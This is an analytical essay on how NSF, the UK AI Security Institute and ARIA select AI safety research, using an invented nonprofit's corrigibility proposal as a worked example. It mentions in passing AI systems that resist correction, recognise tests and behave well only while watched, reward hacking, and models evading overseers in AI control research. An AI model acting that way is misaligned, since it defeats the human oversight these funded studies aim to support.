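Here, the invented nonprofit from the first section is based in California, and its plan no longer includes experiments. It is asking for $600,000 over two years to work out when an AI system that could resist correction would still accept it. Two researchers will propose definitions, look for counterexamples, and prove what they can about an idealised planner, a mathematical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

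The team could apply, and its subject fitted parts of the call well. NSF's list of failures that developers should prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives". Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

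NSF also asked for ways to detect unforeseen dangers, and for methods of reverse-engineering a trained model to find unexpected behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, a description that covers much of interpretability research. It counted general-purpose models that others adapt to many uses as learning-enabled systems. A researcher studying unwanted goals in language models could therefore reasonably argue that their work was in scope.

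NSF required each proposal to contain sections headed Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation, and said it would return without review any proposal that lacked one of them.

Under Components, applicants had to describe the learned parts of their system and explain why they suited it. The nonprofit does not study any particular system. It could name its idealised planner or future AI agents, but the planner does not learn from data, and nobody can describe the agents' parts yet.

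The Rationale had to state in plain language what safety meant for the whole system and why it was critical. That meaning had to be based on either a precise mathematical definition with error bounds or measurements. A team studying how people can correct an AI system could easily explain why this matters, but it could not give a settled definition because it was seeking funding to find one. A provisional definition might have satisfied a generous reviewer.

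The Safety Plan had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe and give an automated, semi-automated or interactive technique for measuring how safe it was. Two people searching for counterexamples would not have met the second requirement. They might have described checking their theorems with a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and verifies each step, as an interactive technique, but it would not have measured anything about a real system.

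The proposal would have failed on validation. NSF wanted rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with an actual learning-enabled system, though a small-scale system was enough. The team has nothing to put in a validation section. If it had left the section out, NSF staff would have rejected the proposal before any outside reviewer read it. A paragraph promising that colleagues would check the proofs might have got the proposal past the staff, but reviewers also had to judge the validation plan, and even an alignment specialist who loved the idea could not honestly have said that the plan met that criterion.

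The team could have made the proposal fit the programme without changing its subject. The new version might be called "SLES: Do AI agents keep accepting correction as it costs them more?", since NSF wanted titles to begin with the programme's initials. Its Components would be an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, which the team trains to do office tasks in a simulated company, and a monitor. The monitor is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and raises an alarm if the model seems about to resist an instruction.

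The Rationale would then define acceptance of correction. When an authorised user changes the task, the agent drops the old task within three steps and does nothing to block or hide the instruction. Let *p* be the probability that the agent breaks this rule in a scenario drawn at random from a stated collection. The team wants to show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is at most 0.01. If the agent passes *n* independent scenarios without a failure, the team can say this when

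0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

so it needs at least 299 scenarios. A test that allows for one failure needs 473, and showing that *p* is at most one in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 scenarios without any failures.

In the Safety Plan, the team would assume that the user's instructions arrive through a single marked channel, that the agent has no internet access, and that the penalty for switching tasks is never more than ten times the largest penalty in training. A program would generate the scenarios, run the agent and score its behaviour, which meets the requirement for an automated technique.

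For Validation, the team would run the tests on models of three sizes, with penalties both inside and beyond the training range. It would also deliberately train one model to resist, to check that the scoring program and the monitor catch it. The team would use the theory from its conceptual work to predict which models begin to resist, and at what penalty. Those predictions should be more accurate than ones based on the size of the penalty alone. If the team wanted $1.2 million for a Synergy project, it would also have to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, such as a coding assistant that a university already runs. NSF would return a Synergy proposal without review if it lacked that experiment.

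Reviewers from machine learning or control theory could judge most of this new version. But it mentions the original question only in a paragraph of motivation. That question was whether a system much more capable than today's would accept correction, including one that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A good result would support a claim about small models in a simulated office under the stated assumptions. The conceptual alignment specialist who would have liked the original most might well score this version lower.

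NSF had good reasons for requiring validation. The requirement gave reviewers from different fields something in common to judge, and it hindered applicants who merely added the word "safety" to an ordinary machine learning project. NSF also tried to exclude such projects directly, by ruling out those whose main route to safety was better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. But the validation requirement put research on systems that do not exist yet at a disadvantage. Better reviewers could not have changed this, because NSF had set the requirement in its call for proposals.

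NSF also would not fund research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out most work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. It is unclear whether this also excluded AI control, an area of alignment research that looks for ways to use a model safely even if the model is trying to get around its overseers. A strict program officer could have called such a model an adversary, while another might have classed the work as monitoring for unsafe behaviour, which NSF wanted. NSF did fund a project that trains adversarial traffic scenarios to find faults in self-driving software, so applicants could at least use adversaries to test a system. By 2025 interests had changed, and one of the workshop's four discussion groups dealt with attacks on language models and AI agents.

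NSF could also be flexible about definitions. Applicants had to explain how their systems would be safe "end to end", which people usually take to mean a guarantee for the whole system rather than its separate parts. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, quotes Nikolai Matni, a control theorist at Pennsylvania, saying that his team instead applied the phrase to the whole process of designing a system, deploying it, and revising the design in response to what goes wrong. NSF funded the project, which Matni planned to test on a four-legged robot in search-and-rescue exercises. He said he could accept losing a few robots along the way. An alignment team that redefined a term in the call might have got the same latitude, but it could not have offered a test like this for the systems it worries about most, because a single failure of those systems could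 be very harmful.

### The awards

In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects, two more than it had planned, for a total of $10.9 million. It announced them with a list of titles and institutions.

The list of second-round projects is reconstructed from the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda for the 2025 meeting, which has 21 short talks by the programme's investigators. Twelve of the speakers belong to first-round projects, and the other nine are presumed to represent the second round. Other records confirm three of the nine. *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) reports an $800,000 award to Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, lists awards starting in October 2024 for Tianyi Zhang and for Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, whose project Andreas Malikopoulos presented at the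 meeting. The reconstruction would miss any second-round team that gave no talk, just as it would have missed Princeton's first-round team, which appears on the list NSF published for that round.

Each project's field in the table is that of the person who presented it at the workshop, even if someone else was its official lead. Nobody presented the Princeton project, so its field comes from NSF's summary. "Control or robotics" includes cyber-physical systems, and "AI" includes machine learning and automated planning. Some titles are shortened.

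| Round | Project | Institutions | Presenter | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild | Wisconsin–Madison | Sharon Li | AI |
| 1 | Vision-Based Maximally-Symbolic Safety Supervisor | Princeton | None | Control or robotics |
| 1 | Safety under Distributional Shift in Power Systems | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Ming Jin | Control or robotics |
| 1 | Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Xian Yu | AI |
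| 1 | Specification-guided Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning | Pennsylvania | Dinesh Jayaraman | Control or robotics |
| 1 | A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety | Harvard | Hanlin Zhang | AI |
| 1 | Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning | Illinois, South Carolina | Naira Hovakimyan | Control or robotics |
| 1 | Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Nikolai Matni | Control or robotics |
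| 1 | CRASH (stress tests for self-driving software) | Virginia | Madhur Behl | Control or robotics |
| 1 | Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Dung Hoang Tran, Weiming Xiang | Formal methods or software |
| 1 | Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation | UCLA, Illinois | Cho-Jui Hsieh | AI |
| 2 | Model-based and Model-free Learning | Cornell, Georgia Tech | Andreas Malikopoulos | Control or robotics |
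| 2 | Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty | Utah | Daniel Brown | Control or robotics |
| 2 | Efficient Model Editing | Illinois | Han Zhao | AI |
| 2 | NetSafe (safe graph neural networks) | Illinois | Hanghang Tong | AI |
| 2 | A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems | Southern California | Lars Lindemann | Control or robotics |
| 2 | Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations | New Hampshire | Momotaz Begum | Control or robotics |
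| 2 | No Bad Surprises | Oregon State, UT Austin, UMass Amherst | Sandhya Saisubramanian | AI |
| 2 | Testing and Debugging Autonomous Vehicles | Purdue | Tianyi Zhang | Formal methods or software |
| 2 | Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem | Ohio State | Xueru Zhang | AI |

By this rule, ten of the 20 projects belong to control or robotics, eight to AI, and two to formal methods or software. Some projects fit more than one category. Those that Jayaraman, Lindemann and Hsieh presented also rely on formal specifications or verification, and moving all three would raise the formal methods and software total to five.

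Every institution on the list is a university or part of one. No nonacademic safety organisation won a grant in the first round or appears in the nine known projects from the second, although nonprofits could apply in both.

Many of the winning teams defined safety in concrete terms. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes it as avoiding accidental failures that lead to hazards, such as collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. Tong and He (2025), in *NetSafe*, define it as assurance that a model keeps performing well despite outside disturbances or a change in its data. Both are useful goals, but they are fairly different from reducing the risks of advanced AI, the category under which Open Philanthropy had filed its grant.

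Two second-round projects are clearly alignment research. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) starts from the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A robot can learn a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, by watching people or taking their feedback, but people make mistakes and several reward functions may explain the same behaviour. Brown plans to calculate how badly a robot could perform given that uncertainty, design "unit tests" that check whether its learned goals match a person's, and train robots that behave acceptably under any of the plausible reward functions.

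In *No Bad Surprises*, Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025) aim to reduce surprises caused by a mismatch between the norms an agent has learned and those its designers expect it to follow. One example is a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones.

Four other projects have some alignment content:

- Harvard's team works on mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour, in both the near and the long term.
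- NSF's summary of the UCLA project mentions aligning AI systems with human values and social norms, among several other aims.
- Begum's robots learn safe behaviour from human demonstrations, which is close to Brown's problem.
- Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, asks how to stop groups of learning agents from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

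Between two and six of the 20 projects could count as alignment research, depending on how strictly one defines the term. None appears to be conceptual in the way the invented proposal was before its rewrite. Harvard's project comes closest, and its funding shows that NSF would pay for theory. An outsider could find out how strictly NSF applied the rule by requesting Harvard's proposal and reading what the team wrote under Validation.

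These results partly fit Larks's prediction. Most winners came from neighbouring fields, and some borrowed heavily from NSF's vocabulary. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* begins with several sentences that follow the call almost word for word, including one about the limited assurance that testing on a fixed set of examples provides. Applicants commonly echo a call, though, so the similar wording is weak evidence of whether the research itself changed. Control theorists had worked on safe machines for decades before NSF's programme asked for research of this kind, so they had little to relabel.

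Brown's 2021 paper came out before the programme existed, so he is a counterexample to a strong version of the prediction. A weaker version, that real alignment researchers are a small minority of the winners, would still be consistent with one winner like him, or even three.

It is too early to say what most of the projects have achieved. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* gives $750,000 as the university's share of a first-round project and September 2027 as the end date. The two second-round awards listed on CPS-VO run until the same month.

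### Who applied

NSF does not seem to have made public how many proposals it received or who submitted them. Neither its announcement of the first awards nor the workshop report gives a number. Littman told Federal News Network that the agency had received "some really fantastic proposals" but did not say how many. Mallon called the competition selective because only 11 teams won, but its selectivity cannot be judged without knowing how many proposals NSF received.

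The missing number of proposals submitted matters most for the nonacademic safety organisations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one proposal in five succeeded and that these organisations' proposals were as good as everyone else's. The chance that all their proposals would fail is about 50 percent if they submitted three over the two rounds, 11 percent if they submitted ten, and 1 percent if they submitted 20. With 20 proposals, their absence from the winners would be strong evidence that something about the rules, the reviewers or the proposals counted against them. With three or none, it would be almost no evidence of how NSF treated them.

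There are reasons to think few applied. Larks had pointed out that an alignment nonprofit with a private funder could often get a faster decision through a shorter form. NSF wanted a project description of up to 15 pages, aimed to decide within six months, and warned that proposals from new grantees could take longer. But private money had become scarce by the second deadline, and $800,000 would have paid for several researchers for a year or more.

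NSF could answer much of this without identifying any applicant by publishing how many proposals it received from universities and from nonprofits, and how many from each group it returned without review.

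## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's science department, opened its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. UK AISI's own researchers reviewed applications first and rejected about seven applicants in eight, whereas at NSF outside panels judged every proposal that met the formal rules. The Alignment Project comes close to the arrangement that NSF's critics trusted, because people who work on alignment decided which proposals went forward.

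UK AISI launched the fund with £15 million (about $20 million), a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The founding partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the public funders UKRI and ARIA, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The fund offered grants of up to £1 million and £5 million of AWS computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Private investors could also put venture capital into companies working on alignment.

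Six more backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute, joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million, reported in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, was almost half of the increase.

### From a short form to a funding decision

Applicants began with an expression of interest. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they had 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. The form was far shorter than an NSF proposal. UK AISI then judged each one on five criteria:

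- relevance to the fund's aims;
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget;
- innovation, meaning more than a small improvement on existing work;
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a plausible way for others to use them;
- capacity, meaning that the team and the resources it asks for are likely to deliver.

UK AISI invited the applicants it liked best to write a full proposal with the help of a research sponsor, an institute researcher matched to the topic. Over three or four weeks, the sponsor could help narrow the question, criticise the method and adjust the budget, and would check the final draft. UK AISI had already tried this in its Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme for universities and nonprofits that opened in March 2025 and is described in UK AISI's *Grants*.

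A separate group of expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the institute kept sponsors out of this group to avoid "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will naturally want it to win. The reviewers gave recommendations to a Selection Board, which made the decisions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the results, refers instead to a "moderation board", probably the same body. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, which UK AISI does not seem to have published.

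The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 12.6 percent of applications were shortlisted, 59 percent of those were funded, and the overall success rate was at most 7.5 percent. At least 94 percent of rejections came at the first stage, before the separate reviewers had seen any applications.

Fundraising probably explains much of the high success rate at the second stage. Sixty projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's grant as paying for additional projects that had already passed review, which suggests that the reviewers had approved more work than the fund could then afford.

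### The one-week sift

Applications closed at the end of 10 September 2025, and UK AISI planned to release the shortlist on 17 September, leaving five working days for review. At 20 minutes each, reading 800 forms once would take 267 hours, or a full week for about eight people. Having two people read each form would take about fifteen people. An institute with over 100 technical staff could manage this, though it would be hard for a single team. Staff could also have started before the deadline, since applications had been open since July.

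UK AISI does not appear to have said publicly whether it met the deadline. The later part of the schedule seems to have slipped. UK AISI planned to tell applicants the final result by 19 November, but the government announced the awards three months later. One winner, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced its own award on 10 February. Winners may have heard privately much earlier.

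UK AISI told applicants that it would forward eligible forms to the research sponsors for a quality review, the sift, and that it would consider conflicts of interest from that stage on. It has not named the sponsors. Several members of its Alignment Team later left to found a nonprofit, Resolution, and wrote that the team had run the fund. Most of the sponsors therefore probably came from that team, but this is an inference.

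Quick review of short forms by specialists has advantages for early-stage work. A reader who knows the alignment literature can tell from a paragraph whether an idea is new, while a computer vision researcher might need several pages of background. But the forms gave each applicant's name, organisation and publication profile, and a hurried specialist in a small field will recognise many of the names.

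### Who advised and who scored

UK AISI has named seven expert advisers. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University work on machine learning. Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University are theoretical computer scientists. Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Marcelo Mattar of New York University study the mind. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control.

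These seven are documented only as advisers. On the fund's website, UK AISI said their job was to guide the fund's "direction and research focus", and Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* describes the board's role similarly. The government went a little further in its press release and said the board led the project. None of these accounts mentions the advisers scoring proposals. Some advisers may have done so as expert reviewers, but UK AISI does not seem to have published the reviewers' names.

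It is also unclear whether the expert reviewers came from outside the institute. The rules required them to be independent of the research sponsors, but a sponsor's colleague could meet that condition.

The advisers are still some evidence of the kinds of experts UK AISI consults. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praised the fund for supporting approaches that seek provable guarantees, which formal methods researchers also seek. But the seven advisers included two cognitive scientists and the head of an alignment nonprofit, and none is known mainly for fairness research. The critics expected a different mix at a public funder.

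### Feasibility and track record

UK AISI did not require applicants to test anything on a working system. It told them it had no preference between theory and experiment, and that a project could deliver papers, code, simulations or prototypes. A conceptual proposal that would have failed NSF's validation requirement could therefore compete for this funding.

The invented nonprofit's original plan, which asked for £350,000 over eighteen months, would fit one of the fund's two goals, designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The team had not yet defined "accepting correction", but it could describe how it would look for a definition and what it would deliver. It would have more trouble with actionability, for which UK AISI wanted applicants to explain how people would use the findings and to consider the needs of industry or regulators. The team could say that developers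 might build its definition into their pre-release tests, but a strict reviewer might consider that use too remote.

Applications had to pass all five criteria, which works against proposals that are strong on some and weak on others. UK AISI does not seem to have published its scoring scale, but if reviewers scored each criterion from 0 to 10 with a pass mark of 5, a proposal with 9 for relevance, 4 for feasibility, 9 for innovation, 6 for actionability and 7 for capacity would fail despite averaging 7. A proposal with 6 on every criterion would pass. Early-stage ideas tend to have uneven scores like the first proposal's. A research sponsor could help fix a weak plan, but only after the proposal had been shortlisted. UK AISI may have applied the criteria more flexibly when shortlisting, because it told applicants at a webinar that it would judge the first forms "holistically".

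To show its track record, each team listed its five most relevant outputs, such as publications, preprints, patents or products. A team could therefore compete without a journal paper. The nonprofit could list its two papers and three of its online essays, but the essays might have counted for less because UK AISI said it preferred publications.

When asked whether career changers with little research experience could apply, UK AISI said approval was less likely without evidence that the applicant had delivered work in the field. Talented newcomers with original ideas faced much the same problem as at NSF.

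### What small organisations still had to manage

Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, and so could teams of one or two people. UK AISI said it might match independent researchers with an organisation to receive the money for them. The fund paid all eligible costs, including part of an organisation's overheads.

But UK AISI paid monthly in arrears, after the grantee had reported on its milestones. The hypothetical nonprofit would spend about £19,400 a month. If each payment arrived a month after the end of the month it covered, the nonprofit would have spent about £39,000 before receiving any money. If a late milestone delayed the first payment by another two months, it would need about £78,000. A university could easily cover that, but a nonprofit with three employees could run out of cash. UK AISI would consider making one payment in advance, but only in exceptional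 circumstances.

Other rules also favoured established institutions:

- The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which kept most PhD students from leading a project.
- UK AISI checked applicants' finances and would stop an application if it found signs of instability. A new organisation has few accounts to show.
- UK subsidy law limits organisations that sell goods or services on a market to £315,000 of certain grants over three financial years. The cap does not normally affect nonprofits, but one that sells safety tests to AI companies might have to worry about it.
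- Companies might be offered an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.
- Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback. About 700 teams learned that they had not made the shortlist without learning which criterion they had failed.

The lack of feedback also makes it harder for outsiders to check the process, because applicants whom UK AISI rejected at the first stage have no reviews they could publish, unlike NSF applicants.

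### What won

UK AISI said that the 60 projects spanned fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The winners came from eight countries. The table covers eight projects that UK AISI or the winners' institutions described when they announced the awards. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of them, and Amii, a Canadian AI institute, announced another two (Amii, 2026). The field listed for each project is that of the people leading it.

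| Project | Institution | Type | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Nonprofit safety organisation | Machine learning |
| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Yale, MIT | University | Economics |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Stanford | University | Physics |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | University | Learning theory |
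| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | University | Statistics |
| Models' awareness of being tested | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Research institute | Machine learning |
| Trustworthy AI (Linglong Kong) | Amii | Research institute | Statistics |
| Trustworthy AI (Bei Jiang) | Amii | Research institute | Statistics |

Four of the eight awards went to universities, three to research institutes and one to a nonacademic safety organisation. These proportions may not hold for the other 52 awards, because UK AISI picked its examples to show variety and large institutions are more likely to announce grants.

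LawZero's award shows that a nonacademic safety organisation could win funding, though none did among the known awards of NSF's programme. But Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, founded LawZero, so its award is little evidence of an unknown organisation's chances.

Some of the projects are also closer to conceptual alignment research than anything NSF is known to have funded. Ben Van Roy of Stanford plans to develop a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. Neither project has an obvious working system on which to test its results.

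One part of Bergemann and Morris's project seems to go beyond their existing work, although Larks might suspect them of only relabelling it. They want to study how to shape an AI system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers and forgets, which economists cannot do with people. The specialists at UK AISI also sought the kind of outsiders Larks feared, inviting applications from researchers who had never considered alignment before.

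The comparison with NSF cannot show how much the reviewers affected what was funded. The Alignment Project also had different rules, took applications from other countries, and opened two years later, when many more researchers were interested in alignment.

### Company money

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon make or sell the kinds of systems that the funded researchers study, and OpenAI's grant alone makes up about a fifth of the fund. These companies have an interest in what the research finds, and might prefer projects that lead to useful fixes over ones that could show their safety methods do not work.

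The rules let any funder score applications by its own criteria, so companies could act on such preferences. OpenAI has said that its grant does not influence the selection process, which is fairly believable because the company joined after the proposals had been reviewed. The same argument doesn't apply to Anthropic and AWS, which had been partners from the start.

A company's preferences might not affect which projects get funded, even if it chooses the projects it pays for. If it pays for twelve projects that governments and philanthropists would have funded anyway, those funders' money goes to the next twelve on the list. The company's preferences matter only if it pays for projects that the other funders would not have funded. Checking this would require knowing which funder paid for each award, and only some of that information is public. For example, the UK's science department pays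 for the ELLIS Institute's project, and a programme at the Canadian research organisation CIFAR pays for Amii's two.

The ELLIS project is also evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Its researchers will study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. If models can, and behave better during tests, the safety results that companies publish are less reliable than they seem. The coalition backed this project even though it could embarrass every company in it. However, the money came from the government.

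Companies could more subtly influence which questions the fund covers. Both of the fund's goals concern how to make advanced AI safe, on the assumption that someone will build it. A proposal on whether companies should build it at all would have fit poorly, although UK AISI did accept governance research that matched its priorities. The British government may well have wanted this focus without any encouragement from companies. Applicants may also have censored themselves, since many alignment researchers rely on companies for access to models or hope to work for one.

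Two advisers' ties raise similar questions. Transformer reported at the launch that Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. Bengio's LawZero won a grant from a fund he helped to guide, though LawZero is prominent enough that it might have won anyway, and nothing public suggests that Bengio took part in the decision. UK AISI could resolve these questions by publishing which advisers and reviewers recused themselves from which proposals.

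### Whether the specialists favoured their own agenda

Reviewers who work on alignment have their own theories about what will succeed. UK AISI acknowledged that many questions in the fund's research agenda were about scalable oversight and debate because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those topics. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate is one proposed method, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, helped develop debate.

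This could have skewed the results even if every reviewer was fair. An applicant interested in debate could read a detailed list of open problems and write 500 words that matched it closely, while an applicant in an area that the agenda covered in only a few lines had to guess what UK AISI wanted.

UK AISI did try to look beyond its own interests, and said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrated. Its agenda, *Our priority research areas*, arranged questions by discipline so that newcomers could find those in their own field, and pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Of the eight projects in the table, only Scientist AI looks much like debate, because one part of the system proposes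 hypotheses and another checks them.

Reviewers can be open to many disciplines and still prefer one style of research. The team that ran the fund believed strongly in theory. When its members founded Resolution, they wrote that, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, experiments at AI companies were unlikely to give enough confidence that things will go well. The areas that excited them included complexity theory, learning theory and game theory, all of which the fund supported. Someone with these views will probably rate a mathematical model of misalignment higher than a typical machine learning reviewer would, and might be less impressed by a modest but useful experiment on monitoring.

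Whether that is bias or good judgement depends on whether they are right about theory, which other specialists dispute. UK AISI has data that would help, because every applicant had to choose a priority area on the form. Suppose 30 of the 100 applicants who chose scalable oversight made the shortlist (30 percent), compared with 71 of the other 700 (about 10 percent). A gap that large would be a reason for concern, but it could also mean that the strongest researchers had applied in the area where the agenda was best. To separate the two explanations, UK AISI could remove the names from a sample of the forms and ask alignment researchers with other views to judge those forms again.

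### The cancelled second round and the team's departure

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for the summer, and a notice to expect one was still on the fund's website in March. But by August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

Between those two notices, many of the people behind the fund left. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's Alignment Team were starting a nonprofit with Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. They first called it Sequent, then Resolution. The founders from UK AISI are Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of the team joined them. Irving is Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist, according to an interview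 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, roughly three to four times the size of the fund its founders had run.

UK AISI does not seem to have explained why it dropped the second round. The departures may have contributed, since the fund needed researchers who could screen hundreds of applications and then work with each shortlisted team. A lack of new money or a change of priorities could also be the reason.

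The departures show a risk in relying on in-house specialists. UK AISI had concentrated much of its expertise in one team, which another employer could hire away. NSF, by contrast, draws on hundreds of volunteers, so losing a few makes little difference.

The winners still need that expertise. Research sponsors typically speak to their grantees every month, and monthly payments depend on progress reports. The ELLIS Institute's grant lasts two years, so its sponsor's job will continue until about 2028. Finding replacements may not be easy. Resolution's founders wrote that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that their own hiring could make the shortage worse.

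## Selection by a programme director or a council: ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the US AI Forge

At the Alignment Project, specialists drew up the shortlist, but separate reviewers and a board had to agree on the winners. ARIA, one of that project's partners, gives a single specialist more power. It hires a programme director, lets them choose a technical bet, and funds research to pursue it. The British government modelled ARIA on DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research. In June 2026, DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge, a programme on AI safety topics in which a Governing Council picks the winners.

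### The bet behind Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple (usually known as davidad), had worked on alignment before he joined the agency. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the first call, ARIA thought that existing safety techniques had serious limitations and that very little research had gone into quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple's thesis was that formal methods could provide such guarantees, even for the work of an untrusted AI system.

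Under this plan, people first write a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. They also write a specification of what must not happen. The AI system then produces a controller that makes the decisions and a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in that world model. A fairly simple program can check the certificate.

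For example, suppose an AI system writes software to run a furnace, which fails if it gets too hot. Call its distance from that temperature *k* steps. In the world model, the controller moves the furnace one step further from failure with probability 2/3 each minute, and one step closer with probability 1/3. The AI system offers the formula *V*(*k*) = (1/2)ᵏ as its certificate. The checking program confirms that *V* is 1 at the point of failure and that its average value never rises from one minute to the next:

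(2/3)(1/2)ᵏ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/2)ᵏ.

A standard theorem then shows that the chance that the furnace ever fails is at most *V*(*k*), which is less than 1 in 1,000 if the furnace starts ten steps away. The operators don't need to know how the AI system found the formula or whether it was trying to deceive them. ARIA funds Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham to work on this kind of certificate, called a supermartingale certificate.

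The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the controller actually moves the furnace away from failure 55 percent of the time, the chance of eventual failure is about 13 percent, more than 100 times the certified figure. A more careful team might say only that this probability is between 55 and 70 percent, and require a certificate that holds in the worst case. The certified risk would then be about 13 percent, which is a weaker guarantee but a correct one. ARIA asked its first group of researchers for mathematical languages that could express this kind of uncertainty.

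It is much harder to write a world model or specify what counts as harm for an AI system that advises a government or runs a company. Safeguarded AI therefore rests on a disputed view about which safety research is likely to succeed. A panel with mixed backgrounds might not have agreed to spend £59 million on the programme.

### How ARIA judged proposals

Applicants to the first call, on theory, had about seven weeks in April and May 2024 to write a proposal of at most four pages. In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024), ARIA told them to explain why their idea was "plausibly critical" to the call's aims and to list the known technical risks. They had to give metrics only "if applicable", and ARIA had no validation requirement like NSF's to hinder purely theoretical proposals. ARIA also asked what they would work on if it turned them down. This question could help guard against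 the relabelling that Larks feared, because a team that would do the same research anyway has no good answer to it.

ARIA's *Project Review and Selection Process* (2024) requires the programme director and at least three other experts to review each full proposal. At least two of the experts must come from outside the agency, and at least one reviewer must be based in the UK. Some calls begin with a short concept paper, after which ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal. The agency's chief executive approves those recommendations. The rules are dated June 2024, just after the theory call closed, so ARIA may have handled that call a little differently.

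The director's part in the review is documented, but the names of the outside experts do not seem to be public. Given how the agency works, the director probably chose many of them. Even if the other reviewers could outvote the director, they would be judging how well a proposal served the director's thesis.

This arrangement makes conflicts of interest harder to handle. A programme director drawn from a small field will know many of the applicants, and ARIA cannot easily replace the person whose judgement the programme depends on, as an NSF program officer can replace a reviewer who once wrote a paper with an applicant. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 Proposal Guidelines* (2024), for a later call on how people and institutions would use the technology, told applicants to describe any perceived conflict with the programme director.

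### Who won, and whose preferences counted

ARIA accepts applications from individuals, universities, companies and charities, including foreign ones, but usually expects most of the work to happen in the UK. It planned 10 to 16 theory awards from a first-year budget of up to £3.5 million, an average of roughly £220,000 to £350,000 per award.

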